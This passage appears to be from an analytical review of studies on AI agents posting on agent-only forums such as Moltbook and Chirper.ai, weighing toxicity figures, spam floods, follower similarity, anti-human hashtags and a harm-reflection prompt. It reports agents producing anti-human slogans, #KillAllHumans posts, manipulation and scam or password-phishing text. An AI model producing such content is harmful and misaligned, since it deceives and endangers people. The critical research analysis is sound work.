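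This conflicts less with Feng and colleagues' finding than it seems to, because an agent can stray from its persona without moving closer to its own popular posts. The data also differ, since Li and colleagues' record ends on 8 February, the day before the surge in token trading, and leaves out posts repeated more than 1,000 times. Their test also has a weakness. Over half of all posts on Moltbook never received an upvote, according to Zerhoudi and colleagues, so the best and worst posts in many blocks may have differed by only a vote or two, giving agents little to learn from.

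### One hour on 31 January

Jiang and colleagues sorted the posts from the first five days by topic and level of toxicity. A language model assigned the labels, which agreed with those of human experts on 91.86% of a sample of 381 posts. Technology had the highest share of posts rated safe, 93.11%. Politics had the highest share of toxic posts, 36.86%, but it had only 624 posts, so it contributed about 230 of the 4,634 toxic ones. Most of the toxic posts came from a category for abstract opinions on subjects such as philosophy and power, where 30.29% of 9,028 posts were toxic.

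The averages don't show that agents published 3,987 of the 4,634 toxic posts within a single hour, starting at 16:00 UTC on 31 January. The table, calculated from Jiang and colleagues' figures, separates that hour from the rest.

| | All five days | The hour from 16:00 | All other hours |
|---|---|---|---|
| Posts | 44,376 | about 7,490 | about 36,890 |
| Toxic | 10.4% | 53.2% | 1.8% |
| Manipulative | 6.7% | 13.0% | 5.4% |
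| Malicious | 1.4% | 0.4% | 1.6% |

Jiang and colleagues found that busier hours generally had a higher share of harmful posts, with a correlation of 0.77. They compare this to deindividuation, in which people in a crowd lose their usual restraint. The $SHIPYARD post appeared at 15:13, shortly before the surge, and they suggest that its call to resist may have contributed.

A simpler possible explanation is spam from a single account. An agent named Hackerclaw published 4,535 nearly identical posts, often seconds apart, with slogans such as "AI Agents United – No more humans". Jiang and colleagues don't say whether all of these posts appeared in the same hour. That would have required one every 0.8 seconds, which is fast but possible for a program. If so, most of the toxic posts from Moltbook's first five days came from one account repeating itself, and the number of hostile posts would have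 soared without any agent influencing another.

A flood of this kind would also explain part of the correlation, because it raises both the number of posts and the harmful share. Growth could explain more of it, because the quietest hours were mostly in the first days, when agents did little but greet one another, and the busiest came later, when they discussed many other things.

Shellraiser's post received three times as many upvotes as the $SHIPYARD post and appealed just as strongly to a common cause, but agents published only 12 toxic posts in the hour it appeared. A popular appeal to group loyalty was evidently not enough to cause a surge in hostility.

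### A year of following one another

The year of posts that Hashemi and Macy collected from Chirper.ai is better suited to studying gradual change, because agents there chose whom to follow and many stayed connected for months.

Agents tended to follow accounts whose posts already resembled their own, on average 1.91 times as similar as the posts of other agents. Over the following year, the similarity between connected agents increased about sixfold. It also grew among the 4,805 agents that had no backstory, so similar backstories don't fully explain the increase. Meanwhile, the posts of agents with a backstory came to resemble that backstory less.

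One would expect this if agents influence those who follow them, but it could also happen if all agents on the site became more alike, for instance because its operators changed the model or the prompts. Hashemi and Macy found that software for detecting machine-written text recognised the posts more easily over time. They attribute this to agents reinforcing one another's style, but a change of model could have the same effect.

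Comparing connected agents with unconnected ones would help. Suppose the similarity of connected pairs rises from 0.05 to 0.30, which is a sixfold increase, while that of unconnected pairs rises from 0.03 to 0.25. The part that contact might explain is

(0.30 − 0.05) − (0.25 − 0.03) = 0.03

and the remaining 0.22 would have happened anyway. Even the 0.03 might not be influence. Agents can unfollow each other, so pairs that are still connected after a year may be the ones that were growing alike for other reasons. Hashemi and Macy themselves describe their study as descriptive rather than causal.

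Agents can become more similar without becoming hostile. On Chirper.ai, for example, two neighbours would have become more similar if they both started writing about cats, which were among the most popular topics there.

### The two poles of opinion about humans

The two clusters in the agents' average stances on humans, near −1 and +1, may partly come from averaging over very few posts. An agent with no fixed view, equally likely to write a positive or negative post about humans, would have an average of −1 or +1 after one post. It would have a 50% chance of being at one of those extremes after two posts, and a 0.2% chance after ten. Hashemi and Macy included only agents with at least five political posts when they studied political leanings, but they mention no such minimum for posts about humans.

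The camps were at least partly real, because the classifier could usually predict an agent's side from its backstory. It couldn't have done so if the scores were random.

Hashemi and Macy trained and tested the classifier on 2,000 agents, 200 of which were in the test set. Adding the neighbours' posts and opinions raised its F1 score from 80.1 to 83.3 and its accuracy from 83.1% to 85.3%, or only four or five more agents classified correctly. The neighbours' opinions would also carry some information about an agent even if nobody had influenced anybody, because agents prefer to follow similar accounts.

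The hostile agents stayed mixed in with the others. Hashemi and Macy measured this with a coefficient that is 0 if toxic and non-toxic users follow each other as often as chance predicts, and 1 if they never mix. When they counted every agent with at least one toxic post as toxic, the coefficient was 0.064, compared with 0.125 and 0.150 in two networks of people. When they required at least four toxic posts, it was 0.100 for agents and at least 0.200 for people. In human experiments, groups become more extreme when their members are like-minded, so the mixing could have held hostility back. It also put hostile agents in the feeds of more of the friendly ones.

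These findings are consistent with a population divided into camps, with some influence between neighbours, but they don't show escalation. Hashemi and Macy averaged each agent's stance over the whole period, so their results can't show whether an agent became more hostile between its first month and its last. Their labels also don't record how strong the hostility was.

### Calls for rights and calls for killing

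Hashemi and Macy also traced two hashtags that concern humans. #AIRights appeared in April 2023, and 1,833 agents (5.7% of those in the study) took part in discussions under it. Their posts tended to ask for equality and described the relationship between AIs and humans as mutually beneficial. #KillAllHumans appeared a month later, with posts about a fictional "Human Extinction Celebration", and involved 91 agents (0.3%). Both hashtags were busiest at about the same times, in July 2023 and March 2024.

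The demand for rights reached twenty times as many agents as the call for killing. Yet #KillAllHumans was among the most frequent hashtags in posts about humans, so a small number of agents must have used it repeatedly. Someone who looked only at the posts could have thought the idea was spreading widely, but it mostly stayed with the same few accounts.

Hashemi and Macy suggest that the two hashtags spread differently because of who started them. The agent that introduced #AIRights had 71 followers and followed 74 accounts, against an average of about 38. The agent that introduced #KillAllHumans had 9 followers and followed 12. This explanation is plausible, but two hashtags are too few to separate the effect of the author's position from that of the content. Models trained to be considerate may be more willing to repeat a demand for equality than a call for murder. If position matters,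 #KillAllHumans might have spread further had a popular agent introduced it.

### Asking agents to consider the harm

Hashemi and Macy tried a simple remedy on 500 Chirper.ai agents that had posted something toxic. They asked each agent whether it would share the same post again, but first told half of them to consider how the post could affect others' emotions. The agents that received this instruction were 43% less willing to repost.

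The experiment measured only what the agents said they were willing to do, not whether they went on to post less toxic text. Hashemi and Macy caution that intention and action may differ. The instruction also hints at the desired answer, and a model trained to be agreeable may give it. A third group told to consider something irrelevant, such as the length of the post, would show whether any instruction to pause and think has the same effect.

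The instruction may not work on contempt for humans. On a forum where only agents post, agents may well take "others" to mean other agents, and an insult to humanity might not upset any of them. An instruction that mentions human readers would be a more relevant test.

### What agents take with them

Researchers disagree about whether the agents on Moltbook have lasting memory. Zerhoudi and colleagues say they have none that persists between sessions, while Li and colleagues list memory as a feature of these agents. Li and colleagues also say that Chirper.ai's agents lack memory, but Hashemi and Macy write that those agents did remember their past posts and actions. Both descriptions of Moltbook may be partly right. OpenClaw gives an agent a memory file, but the file includes a forum visit only if the agent writes about it, so an agent that takes no notes on a dispute can't carry it into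 the next thread.

In small experiments, agents' own notes apparently strengthened their favouritism towards other agents, and summaries of hostile discussions made later messages more toxic. It is harder to tell whether stored text has these effects on a forum.

Li and colleagues tested whether agents' writing becomes more like the posts they comment on. For each comment, they took the agent's 20 posts before and 20 posts after, and compared both sets with the post it had commented on. As a baseline, they made the same comparison with random posts from the same day. The agents' writing did not become more similar to the posts they had commented on. If this also holds for manifestos against humanity, an agent that comments on one will usually go back to its normal subjects.

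But the test could easily miss a change in attitude. It measures similarity of meaning, which depends heavily on topic, so a post that praises humans and one that expresses contempt for them may count as similar. It covers only agents with at least 40 posts in less than two weeks, and many of these probably posted on a fixed routine. An effect that lasted for two or three posts would almost disappear in an average over 20. The average would also hide large changes in a few agents.

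Hostility could last if a hostile agent became a permanent leader. To look for leaders, Li and colleagues ranked the agents each day by the comments they received, giving more weight to comments from prominent agents. Fewer than ten agents stood out on any day, and the group changed from day to day. The researchers also published 45 posts asking agents to name influential users or notable posts. Only 15 received any comments, and only one of those received valid recommendations, which were inconsistent.

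Li and colleagues conclude that Moltbook has no shared memory. The invalid recommendations support this, but the lack of comments on 30 of the 45 posts doesn't add much. Zerhoudi and colleagues found that the share of posts with at least one comment fell from 90.1% to 32.0% when agents began to visit the site more often on 5 February. If the 45 posts went up after that date, it was about normal for 15 of them to get comments.

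Researchers could isolate the effect of memory directly by running two copies of each agent for several weeks with the same hostile threads in their feeds. One copy would keep its memory file, and the other would start each session with an empty one. At the end, both would comment on the same neutral post about humans. If only the copies with memory wrote more hostile comments than before, the hostility must have carried over through their notes. The researchers could then delete individual notes to find out which ones mattered and whether those contained particular complaints or general judgements about humans.

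A shared grievance can spread without any of this. When token-trading entries flooded Moltbook in February, Feng and colleagues found agents discussing them in 60 submolts that the entries had never reached, and complaining about them in 30 of those. The complaints were about other agents' spam, but they show that agents will object to something that has not affected their own community. An agent might similarly adopt a complaint about careless users even if its own user is careful.

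### Why estimates of hostility differ

Published estimates of how much hostility agents produce range from under 1% to over 30%, mostly because the researchers counted different things.

| What counts | Counted among | Period | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least one post with a toxicity score above 0.5 | Chirper.ai agents | April 2023 to May 2024 | 31% |
| Toxic, manipulative or malicious text | Moltbook posts and comments | 27 January to 9 March 2026 | 27.6% |
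| The same three classes | Moltbook posts | 27 to 31 January 2026 | 18.6% |
| The same, without the hour from 16:00 on 31 January | Moltbook posts | 27 to 31 January 2026 | 8.8% |
| Toxic text only | Moltbook posts and comments | 27 January to 9 March 2026 | 3.1% |
| Anti-human keywords | Moltbook posts | 28 January to 5 February 2026 | 0.47% |

The 31% from Hashemi and Macy is a share of agents, not of posts. The average Chirper.ai agent wrote about 219 posts, so even rare toxicity would catch many agents at least once. If every post had the same small chance *p* of being toxic, then

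1 − (1 − *p*)^219 = 0.31

which gives a *p* of about 0.17%, or one post in 600. The real share is probably higher, since some agents were toxic far more often than others, but 31% of agents doesn't mean anything close to 31% of posts.

The 27.6% figure comes from Zerhoudi and colleagues. Only 3.1 points of it are toxic texts, meaning insults and harassment. Another 7.2 points are malicious texts, such as scams and attempts to obtain passwords. In discussions of tokens and trade, 48.46% of texts were labeled malicious. The rates for individual topics imply 9.6% malicious text overall, rather than 7.2%, so the figures are inconsistent. The remaining 17.3 points are manipulative texts, a broad class that includes both flattery and anti-human rhetoric.

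The labelled examples behind these figures came from Jiang and colleagues. Zerhoudi and colleagues describe them as the work of human experts, but according to Jiang and colleagues, humans labelled only 381 of the posts and a language model labelled the rest. Zerhoudi and colleagues calculated 20 typical points in an embedding space for each level of toxicity, then gave each new text the level of the nearest point. Safe posts outnumbered manipulative ones by eleven to one in the original data, but both levels got 20 points, which makes it easier for a harmless text to be given a rare label. About half of the texts labelled manipulative were about identity, memory or consciousness, so some of them may have been ordinary reflections that resembled a manipulative post.

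The method could also have missed insults. Of the posts that defined the toxic level, 86% came from the one hour on 31 January. If these were mostly copies of a slogan, many of the 20 points represent that slogan, and an ordinary insult may be closer to a point for another level.

Estimates for insults and harassment alone are closer together. Jiang and colleagues estimated 1.8% outside the exceptional hour, Zerhoudi and colleagues 3.1%, and 10a Labs 3.7%. Estimates for the manipulative class vary much more, from about 5% to 17%. The keyword count of 0.47% is unreliable, but it suggests that anti-human rhetoric is only a small part of this class.

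Feng and colleagues applied the same emotion labels to Moltbook and Reddit and found more joy and trust in the agents' writing and more anger in the humans', especially in comments. This is compatible with a high share of harmful text on Moltbook. A scam usually sounds helpful and flattery sounds warm, so a measure of emotion may label both as positive. Because a forum about elections is angrier than one about houseplants, the result also depends on which Reddit forums are compared.

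The 18.6% for January and the 27.6% for the period up to March don't show a rise, because the first figure covers only posts, the second also covers comments, and the researchers labelled them by different methods. Even a consistent weekly measure would be hard to interpret, because Moltbook's operators kept changing the agents' instructions. On 8 February, for example, they limited what agents could do in their first 24 hours. The average number of actions a newcomer took on its first day fell from 33 to 4, almost entirely because newcomers commented less. If newcomers are friendlier than established agents, this change would have made the comments on Moltbook more hostile on average overnight, without any change in the agents' attitudes.
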